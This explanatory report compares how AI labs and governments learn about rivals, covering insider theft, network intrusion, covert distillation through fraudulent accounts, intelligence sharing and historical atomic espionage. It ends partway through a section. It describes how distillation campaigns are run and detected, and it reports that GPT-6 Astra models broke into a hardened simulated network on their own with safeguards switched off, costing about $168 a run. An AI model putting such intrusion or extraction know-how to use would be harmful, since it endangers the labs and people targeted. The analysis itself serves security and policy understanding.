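# How AI Labs and Governments Learn About Their Rivals: Espionage, Alliances, Press, Research and Informal Contact Compared

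## What rivals want to know and how a source is judged

Companies and governments that compete to build advanced AI try to learn how far their rivals have come and what they plan to do next. A lab that thinks it is behind may rush a release or cut its safety testing short, and a government that thinks a foreign lab is about to pull ahead may restrict chip exports or pay for its own programme. Rivals keep much of what matters secret, so observers work from whatever information reaches them. The main channels, or routes by which information about a rival reaches an observer, are espionage, formal sharing with allies, the press and outside analysts, published research together with tests of released models, and informal contact between people in the field.

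Labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind watch one another and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which watch them in turn. A lab employs people who can tell quickly whether a technical claim is plausible, but trade-secret law limits how it may obtain such information. Governments have intelligence services and can compel companies in their own country to hand over documents, but they may still know little about the labs there. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators cannot determine for themselves which systems a company runs internally or what those systems can do, and the oversight that might tell them requires that same information.

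### Five questions about a rival

A rival's released models are the easiest to learn about, because anyone with an account can test them. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and examine its trained parameters, outsiders can study it almost as closely as its developer can. They can't study internal models, which a lab uses but hasn't released, unless the lab agrees or someone breaks in. Observers also want to know a rival's techniques, meaning its training methods, its choice of data and the tricks that keep a large training run from failing. Finally, they want to know its resources, meaning its chips, electricity, money and researchers. These are comparatively hard to hide, because data centres are large and suppliers keep records. Resources limit what a rival can attempt, but they don't show what it has achieved.

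The fifth question is about intentions: what the rival plans to build, release, withhold or use. There may be no settled fact to find, because a lab can change its plans quickly. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. A rival who heard those statements learned what four executives were willing to say in public, but not whether any of their companies would slow down if the others did, which benchmark scores can't show either.

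### Capability and technique

Capability is what a rival's AI systems can do, including systems it has not released. Technique is the know-how that produces a capability. An observer can know about a capability without knowing the technique behind it. After August 1945 every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to build one, even with the help of spies inside the American project. Knowing that a bomb would work was still useful, because it showed that the goal was reachable and so worth the money.

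A lab can sometimes disclose a capability without revealing the technique behind it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A competitor could therefore read that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before without seeing most of the supporting evidence.

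A lab can never cleanly separate what it discloses about a capability from the technique it wants to hide. METR added that some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. Withholding the technique also weakens the claim about capability, since the details are often the best proof. Anthropic had this problem with its Mythos Preview model, whose abilities jumped well above the earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as attributing the gains it could identify to human research, with no significant help from AI, and saying it had interviewed the people involved. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details of the advance were sensitive. Rivals learned that somebody at Anthropic had found something important, but they could not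 verify the rest.

### The gap between released and internal models

Labs can use a model before the public can. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and that some models may never leave the company that built them. In an interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants disagreed about whether labs would release models able to do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and 20% expected public release. The pressures against secrecy that participants named included commercial pressure, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. A lab might also sell a weaker version of a model and keep the full one for itself, in which case testing the product would not show an observer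 what the full model can do.

METR's assessment gave outsiders a rare measurement of the gap between unreleased and public models. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), reproduced figures that it attributed to the assessment's appendix, which lists four unreleased Anthropic models. One dates from 2022. The other three finished training between July and October 2026, and the newest, "Model 4", scored 178.6 on an internal index that combines many benchmarks. The public models Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 174.5 and 172.5. Model 4's lead over Opus 5.5 was about twice Opus 5.5's lead over Mythos 5.1.

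The missing models can change the apparent trend as well as the apparent level. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. With the internal models added, that reading no longer fits, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. This difference is small next to METR's uncertainty, which runs from about 1.3 to 3 times, so the internal data matter more for the shape of the curve than for the exact figure.

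A delay of this kind lets a lead, the time by which one developer is ahead of another, grow unseen. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing, each of two firms sees its own progress at once but sees its rival's only after a fixed lag L, when the rival deploys. Suppose both have agreed to work at a fraction g of full speed, and one secretly returns to full speed. It gains L × (1 − g) before the other can notice. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and the lag is six months, the hidden lead equals three months of full-speed work.

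The word "internal" causes some confusion. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses "internally deployed" for any model that does privileged work inside a lab, even if the public can use it too, and "unreleased" for models that only the lab has. It warns that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess. The distinction matters to a rival because a lab can get more out of a released model than its customers do. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, put the difference in computing power at "like 10,000x". That is a loose figure from a social media post, but an advantage for the lab is plausible, since it can run many more copies of a model, for much longer, than an outside tester can afford.

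### Fidelity, cost and speed

Observers can judge a channel by its fidelity, burden and speed. Fidelity is how closely the channel's reports match the truth about the rival. Burden includes the money and staff the channel requires, the legal risk and retaliation it can bring, and the information the observer gives away in return. Speed is how soon the observer learns a fact after it becomes true at the rival.

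A report can lack fidelity without containing a false statement. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic judged more likely too high than too low, while allowing that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a rival who relied on it would have had a lower and firmer estimate than Anthropic's own.

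More access would not have removed all of the doubt, even for a spy who had copied every file. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version of the report and on extensive other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

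Fidelity also depends on how capabilities are measured, even for models that anyone can test. *How far behind are open models* compared open-weight models with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the eight whose questions are private, probably because developers can tune a model, deliberately or by accident, to questions they have already seen. The research group Epoch AI, using its own combined index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Estimates of the lead can therefore range from four months to ten, depending on the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities of public models are getting harder to measure.

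Cost and speed affect each other. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. METR has limited capacity, so it may publish a result only some time after a model's release, and it skips some models. Spending more on staff would speed up its work. The assessment at Anthropic took 11 weeks, according to 新智元, and depended on the company's willingness to share data and let its employees be interviewed.

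A source's speed is easy to overrate, because delay should be measured from when a fact becomes true inside the rival organization, not from when it is announced. A journalist who described GPT-4 on launch day would have been six months late in reporting what the model could do.

### How far a report should move an observer

For a claim that is either true or false, there is an exact rule for how much a report should change an observer's mind. It uses odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

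posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the observer gave the claim before the report, and the posterior odds are the odds it should give afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

An observer might start by giving a 20% probability to the claim that a rival has an internal model far stronger than anything it has released. The prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. If a careful source reports such a model 60% of the time when one exists and 10% of the time when none does, its report has a likelihood ratio of 6. The posterior odds are then 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. A rumour that circulates 60% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so it would raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.375 and the probability to about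 27%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 rivals in this position, 20 have a hidden model and 80 do not. The careful source correctly reports a hidden model at 12 of the 20 and wrongly reports one at 8 of the 80, so 12 of its 20 reports are right. The rumour also circulates about 12 of the 20, but it circulates about 32 of the 80 too, so it is right in only 12 of 44 cases.

| Source | Reports when true | Reports when false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a report | Probability after silence |
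|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful source | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% | 10% |
| Rumour | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% | 14% |

Both sources catch a real hidden model equally often and differ only in how often they raise false alarms. The interviewed AI researchers described both insider leaks and boasting. Leaks raise the ratio because they make reports more common when there is something to report, while boasting lowers it because it produces reports whether or not there is anything behind them. The last column of the table shows that silence is also evidence, and that the careful source's silence is more informative.

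The false-alarm rate is hard to estimate in practice, because an observer needs past cases in which the truth eventually came out. For a model that a lab never releases, it may never come out. The result is sensitive to this guess. If the careful source raises a false alarm 20% of the time instead of 10%, its ratio falls to 3 and the same report raises the observer's estimate only to 43%. Combining several sources is also difficult, because they may all be repeating the same original source.

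### What delay does to accuracy

An observer estimating a quantity, such as how many months of progress separate two labs, needs to know how large the error is likely to be. Part of the error comes from the report itself, and the rest comes from what the rival has done since.

Suppose a report describes where a rival stood d months ago, with a typical error (a standard deviation) of e months of progress. The observer adds the progress it would normally expect over those d months. The rival's actual progress differs from that expectation by an unpredictable amount each month, typically s. If these monthly surprises are independent of one another and of the error in the report, their variances add up:

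total variance = e² + d·s²

The typical error of the updated estimate is the square root of that sum. Let s be 0.7 months of progress. A precise, nine-month-old report with an error of 1 month has a total variance of 1 + 9 × 0.49 = 5.41, so its typical error is about 2.3 months. A rough, two-week-old report with an error of 2 months has a variance of 4 + 0.5 × 0.49, or about 4.2, so its typical error is about 2.1 months. The rough report is slightly better here, but the precise one would be better if it were less than about six and a half months old.

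These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular lab. With s at 0.7, the surprises outweigh the precise report's own error after two months. From then on, an observer gains more by getting the next report sooner than by making it more exact. For the rough report, that point comes after about eight months. Under the same assumptions, even a perfect test of GPT-4 on the day of its release would have had a typical error of about 1.7 months as an estimate of OpenAI's internal progress at the time, because the model was already six months old.

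The formula's weakest assumption is that monthly shocks are independent. A lab that finds a better training method in March still has it in April, so good months tend to follow good months. In the extreme case, where one surprise repeats in full every month, the shock term grows with the square of the delay. The nine-month-old report then has a typical error of about 6.4 months, while the error of the two-week-old report stays near 2 months.

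Anthropic's recent record doesn't fit the assumption of steady, independent shocks well. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the jump to Mythos Preview exceeded the expected pace by six months or more. With s at 0.7, the formula predicts a surprise of about one month over that two-month period. The pace has also changed. If METR is right that Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled after October 2025, a rival who had perfect information that month and extrapolated the old rate for nine months would have been off by about nine months. At the ends of METR's range, the error would be a little under three months or as much as eighteen.

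## Espionage: insiders, intrusion and covert use of a rival's models

Espionage means getting information that a rival is trying to keep secret. In principle it can reach internal models and unannounced plans, which outsiders can't test or look up. Spying on AI companies has taken three forms. An employee copies documents, an intruder breaks into the company's network, or a competitor uses disguised accounts to ask a released model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and labs routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

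The legal status of covert distillation is less clear than that of theft or hacking. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, notes that American labs treat it as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contract issue. It might also count as taking a trade secret by improper means if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

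The public cases are a skewed sample. Someone had to notice each one and choose to disclose it, so careless thieves are probably over-represented. Most concern thefts from American companies, and little is public about what American intelligence services have learned from inside Chinese labs.

### People inside the rival

An insider has permission to read some of what a rival wants to know, and can often tell which documents matter. Insiders may also know things that nobody wrote down, such as why a training run failed or what the managers argued about. But large companies don't show every employee everything, so an engineer who works on data-centre software may know no more than an outsider about how well the next model is doing.

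The best-documented AI case involves Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice set out the trial evidence in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding one of his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, about 22 months after the first upload.

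The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train large models: its custom Tensor Processing Unit chips, its systems of graphics processors, a network card of its own design, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. A competitor could use such documents to build a better data centre, but Toner points out that stolen chip designs are of little use without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Nothing in the department's description suggests that the files covered Google's release plans or the performance of its unreleased models.

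A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. The judge upheld the theft counts. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes his description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that Ding's lawyers had argued the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. Ding is appealing.

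If the judge was right, a disorganized amateur copied files from one of the world's largest technology companies for eleven months. A trained agent would presumably do better. Companies look for insiders by logging who opens and copies which files and by checking for undeclared outside work. In 2023 Ding was running a company in China, pitching to investors and applying to a government talent programme in Shanghai, which left investigators a lot of evidence to find.

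### Intrusion into a rival's networks

In 2023 an attacker broke into OpenAI's internal communication channels and, in Toner's account, extracted proprietary information about how the company develops its technology. The public learned of the breach from the *New York Times* in July 2024. Toner classes the stolen material as algorithmic secrets, her term for model designs, training recipes, practical know-how and new research ideas. Such a secret may be only a few sentences long. Researchers openly take these secrets with them when they change employers.

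A short secret is hard to protect because copying it leaves almost no trace. The trained parameters, or weights, of a leading model are much larger, at several terabytes by Toner's estimate. That makes them difficult but possible to steal, and gives defenders a large transfer to notice. Someone who has the weights can run and modify the model without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train it.

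The weights of an internal model would be the best evidence of how capable a rival's models are, because an observer who stole them could test the model directly instead of relying on descriptions. The observer would still not learn how the lab trained the model or what it planned to do next, and the lab would keep working while the tests ran.

Internal messages are the better source on intentions, since staff use them to discuss results and schedules. An intruder who can keep reading them may learn of a fact within hours, while one who copies an archive and leaves gets no updates. The messages also contain guesses, complaints and disagreements, and an outsider can't easily tell whose view the company will act on. METR found much of Anthropic's internal evidence ambiguous even with the company's cooperation, and a thief is in a worse position because they can't ask follow-up questions.

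Hackers also target a company's suppliers. In April 2026 they took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American labs, and Toner expects that much of it could help train advanced models. Rivals might also be able to infer from such data which skills the labs were paying to improve.

Toner cites a 2024 analysis by the research organization RAND, which found that frontier AI companies could improve their security immediately in many areas but would need large investments over a longer period to resist more sophisticated attackers.

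### Distillation through disguised accounts

A developer that wants to distil a rival's model sends it many prompts aimed at a narrow skill, such as coding or using software tools, and can train its own model on the answers. It can also have the rival's model invent practice tasks, or grade attempts by the developer's model and use the grades to guide further training. Because Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, Chinese developers that want to use them go through resellers, who run large networks of accounts.

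In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI made similar allegations early in the year, and Toner adds that Google did too.

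Each prompt can look harmless on its own, so Anthropic found the campaigns through patterns such as tens of thousands of similar prompts, hundreds of accounts acting together, and shared payment methods. It then used internet addresses and other data about the requests to identify who was behind the campaigns. It says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

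The campaigns therefore gave Anthropic information about its rivals. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could compare the timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic could see which skills MiniMax wanted and how quickly it reacted. MiniMax gained training data, but it learned little about how capable Anthropic's models were beyond what a modest number of ordinary test questions would have shown. A rival can't distill a model that the lab has not released, and Toner stresses that distillation can't copy even a released model completely.

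On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, made a broader accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they wrote that the six firms had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the "critical core" of the firms' development work, and said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

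Some details of the advisory can't be right. The agencies list the models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in May, August and September 2025, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, which may explain some of the entries, but not GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the period the agencies give. The errors don't undermine the general charge, which several companies had already made from their own records, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which models DeepSeek used to train each of its own.

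The Chinese government responded within a day. The Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as "a normal technical and commercial issue", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The Commerce Ministry had responded similarly to earlier accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* points out that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that developers in both countries commonly distil. DeepSeek had given a narrower answer about R1 in September 2025, when *Nature*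 published its paper on the model. Its researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although its base model had read web pages containing AI-written text.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese development. The campaigns show how much the firms wanted the data, but they don't measure how much it improved their models. Toner agrees that the evidence of distillation is strong and thinks it gave Chinese developers a real boost, but she thinks it is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they follow American labs so closely. One of the other reasons she gives is genuine innovation by Chinese scientists.

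The agencies' "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests roughly a thousand tokens per exchange. At that rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 13 billion tokens and DeepSeek's 150,000 to 150 million. Toner says frontier models are trained on several trillion words, so even MiniMax's total would be well under 1% of that. The data is more valuable than its volume suggests, though, because labs teach reasoning and tool use late in training, with far less text than they use at the start, and a small number of excellent examples can matter a great deal at that stage. The counts also cover only the exchanges Anthropic detected on its own service.

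Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a reply to Anthropic's post, treats distillation today as one way to make synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. On this view, a rival's model is a convenient source of something a lab could get elsewhere. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* adds that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to act as teachers, so developers don't need to use Claude or GPT. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that cutting the labs off completely would set them back only temporarily, and would hurt independent labs more than big technology companies with plenty of their own data.

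The companies that published the accusations also have interests in the matter. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China, and it used its findings to argue that rapid Chinese progress doesn't mean those limits are failing. It may be right, but the number of exchanges isn't enough to tell. A direct test would train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the results, which only the accused labs could do.

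### What stolen techniques are worth

The best statistical evidence on the value of espionage comes from East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service left detailed records of what its informants sent home. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) compares the flow of information from informants in the West between 1970 and 1989 with changes in the productivity gap between West and East German industries. It measures total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The gap tended to narrow when an industry received more information. The paper estimates that without industrial espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A ratio of 50%, for example, would have been about 43%.

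Relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gain. The gain was also larger in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German frontier, perhaps because engineers there could understand and use what they received. On both counts, a strong AI lab a few months behind the leader looks like the kind of recipient that benefits most. However, a state may aim its spies at industries it is already building up, in which case part of the apparent return to spying comes from investment. The 13.3% is also an average over a whole economy and two decades, so it can't be converted into months of lead between two AI labs.

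Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including methods of separating uranium isotopes, plant designs for the Oak Ridge facility and data on plutonium. Alan Nunn May, a physicist who worked in Canada, also supplied 162 micrograms of uranium-235. The most valuable item was probably the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. The design also helped the Soviet Union cope with a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, most of which the Western allies had bought up. The remaining ore was easier to turn into plutonium than into enough uranium-235 for a simpler bomb.

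Soviet intelligence received the implosion design from two sources, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. The second source mattered because the documents could have been an American deception, and the leaders of the Soviet programme had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed. In the earlier example, a careful source raised the probability of a claim to 60%. An equally good second source with independent errors would raise it to 90%. If the second source only repeated the first, or if the same deception had reached both, the probability would stay at 60%.

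Soviet scientists checked, rechecked and adapted the stolen data rather than relying only on agreement between spies, and the work was slow. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, estimated that espionage saved the programme two to three years. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, thought the checking was so laborious that it was an open question whether the spies saved any time, though he agreed that they removed a great deal of uncertainty. Holloway's view seems more likely, since testing a design is usually easier than inventing it, though his figure is a judgement rather than a measurement.

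Distillers face a similar problem. The September advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. The agencies report that the Chinese firms already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

### Evidence of a rival's level and plans

Most of the documented cases concern techniques. There is much less evidence that anyone used espionage to learn how far along a rival was or what it planned to do.

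| Case | What the taker obtained | Evidence of learning a rival's level or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Ding | Documents on Google's chips and data-centre software | None public; he planned to use them in his own company |
| OpenAI breach, 2023 | Internal information on how the company develops AI | None public, though staff discussions could have revealed both |
| Distillation campaigns | Answers from released models | Little beyond what ordinary testing would show |
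| East German informants | Information that raised industrial productivity | Not measured by Glitz and Meyersson |
| Manhattan Project spies | Bomb designs, process data and physical samples | Strong; they reported that the project existed and how it was going |

The atomic spies are the exception. When Hall offered his services in 1944, he said the Soviet Union ought to keep up with the progress of the American experiments. Decades later he claimed that he had at first meant only to reveal that the United States was building a bomb. On either account, he was informing the Soviets about American capabilities and intentions, and he gave them designs as well.

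Part of the imbalance arises because stealing techniques leaves more evidence. Prosecutors can show a jury the stolen files, and sometimes a product that closely resembles the victim's. A lab that learns a competitor's release date only has to change its own schedule, and outsiders may never know why. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that spying on rivals' schedules is rare.

Another reason to expect techniques to dominate is that knowledge of a rival's level goes out of date quickly. With the illustrative figure of 0.7 months for each month's unpredictable progress, even a report that was perfect when written has a typical error of about 2.4 months after a year. A training method still works after a year, although its value falls as other labs discover it. Ding, who collected files for eleven months and kept them for another eight before downloading them, could still have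 had something useful to build with, but his files would have been a poor guide to where Google stood.

### What espionage costs

Ding faced up to ten years in prison on each theft count. On 1 September 2026 he was sentenced to a year less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. His fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Either fine is small compared with what a lab might pay for the right know-how. The atomic spies risked decades in prison or death, and most of them acted from political conviction, perhaps because money alone could not outweigh such penalties. Money is a more plausible motive when the expected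 punishment is a short sentence.

Governments can also retaliate against organizations that stand to gain from espionage. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). In April the State Department had told its diplomats to raise Chinese distillation with their hosts and had prepared a formal protest to Beijing, according to a cable described in Reuters' *US flags DeepSeek, Chinese firms over AI theft allegations* (2026). Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the American response would frighten Chinese labs. In September China's Commerce Ministry made its own threat, promising "resolute countermeasures" if Washington suppressed Chinese AI companies on the pretext of distillation, according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious'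 AI distillation*.

An observer that acts on secret information, or even reveals having it, may lose the source. American codebreakers identified Hall from decrypted Soviet cables after the war. The government would not reveal in court that it could read the cables, and Hall did not confess, so it did not prosecute him. The public did not learn what he had done until 1995. A well-placed human source may take years to replace, but distillers have much less to protect, because a reseller can open another account when a provider bans one of theirs.

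Breaking into a network has meanwhile become much cheaper. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended test network until April. The December network was hardened, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

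The $168 is therefore the cost of computing, not of a successful spying operation against a lab with a security team. Suppose only one attempt in a hundred worked against such a lab, and each attempt still cost $168. The computing bill for one success would average $16,800, which any government or large company could easily afford. The 99 failures would be a bigger problem for the attacker, because each would give the defenders a chance to notice the attack and trace it.

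## Formal sharing between allies, companies and governments

Allies, companies and governments share some information about AI developers by agreement. An ally may pass on an intelligence report, a lab may let a government institute test a model before release, or two labs may share what they know about a suspicious group of customers. The recipient can usually ask questions afterwards, unlike someone who steals the information. But the recipient has to accept the holder's terms, and the holder can stop sharing when the arrangement no longer suits it.

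### How an agreement controls what passes

When a government shares an intelligence report about a Chinese lab with an ally, the agency that collected the information typically keeps control of it, so the ally can't pass it on without permission. An agreement between the two governments sets out which subjects they share and which they withhold. Before sending the report, the agency removes details that could expose the source. It might replace an exact date with a month, or the name of a meeting with "internal discussions". Many American reports have a "tear line", with a cleaned version below it that more people may read. The receiving government decides which of its cleared staff see the report. It usually owes something in return, such as reports of its own, the use of a listening station on its territory, or a promise about what it will do with the information.

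The cleaning makes a report harder to weigh, because an analyst who doesn't know the source can't judge how often it raises false alarms.

An alliance gives its members direct knowledge of one another's programmes, but the only information it gives them about an adversary is what one of them has already collected. If the United States has a source inside a Chinese lab and Britain has none, sharing gives Britain that source's information, including any mistakes in it.

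### British–American atomic research

In 1940 the British government set up the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists, to find out whether an atomic bomb was possible. The committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235, that it would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. Britain gave these findings to the United States, where many scientists still doubted that anyone could build a bomb in time to affect the war.

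The British papers arrived quickly, but Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, locked them in a safe without showing them to his colleagues. Mark Oliphant, a physicist on the MAUD Committee, discovered this when he visited in August 1941, and he began lobbying American scientists in person. In October Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, took the findings to President Roosevelt, who approved a much larger effort. The MAUD Committee was right that a bomb would work, but its schedule was about a year and a half too optimistic.

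Roosevelt then proposed to Churchill that the two countries coordinate the work or run it jointly. British officials held back because they thought they were ahead and worried about American security. By the summer of 1942 the Americans had overtaken them. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should trade on it while it could.

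In January 1943 the Americans announced that they would share only what the British could use during the war. This excluded bomb design and one of the main methods of separating uranium. Bush and his colleague James Conant believed that the United States was now doing most of the work, and they suspected that Britain wanted the know-how to build a nuclear power industry after the war.

Churchill and Roosevelt settled the dispute in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or telling anyone else about it. Scientists working on the same part of the problem could share information fully, but exchanges about large production plants needed separate arrangements. Britain also let the American president decide how it could use the work commercially after the war, which addressed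 Conant's suspicion.

About twenty British scientists then went to Los Alamos, where they learned far more about the American bomb than an outside observer could have. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, was also one of the Soviet Union's best sources. The agreement gave him access to the laboratory because American officials had relied on Britain to vet its own staff.

The Quebec Agreement was easier to break because it was secret. Most members of Congress didn't know about it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made it a crime to give atomic secrets to any foreign country. Britain had to build its own bomb, using what its scientists had learned in America, and tested it in 1952. Full cooperation did not resume until 1958.

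### The Five Eyes

The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of wartime cooperation in codebreaking. Under the British–American agreement of 1946, each side shared its intercepts, translations and methods unless it specifically excluded something. Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, writes in *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?* (2025) that the members now depend on one another so heavily that spying on each other is impractical.

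The alliance's public statements on AI have been about defence. In late 2023 the heads of the five domestic security services met in Silicon Valley and warned that China was stealing secrets in AI, biology and computing, as Shedd (2026) recalled in written testimony to a House committee. In June 2026 the alliance warned about cyber threats that use AI. Adversaries can also read these warnings, so agencies have to leave out anything that would reveal a source. A lab can learn from the warnings that it is a target, but little about how far a rival has come.

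Governments may exchange much more in private. A judgement about a Chinese model that all five governments endorse could rest on a single intercept that one of them shared with the rest, so their agreement may not amount to five independent confirmations.

### Government institutes and access to models

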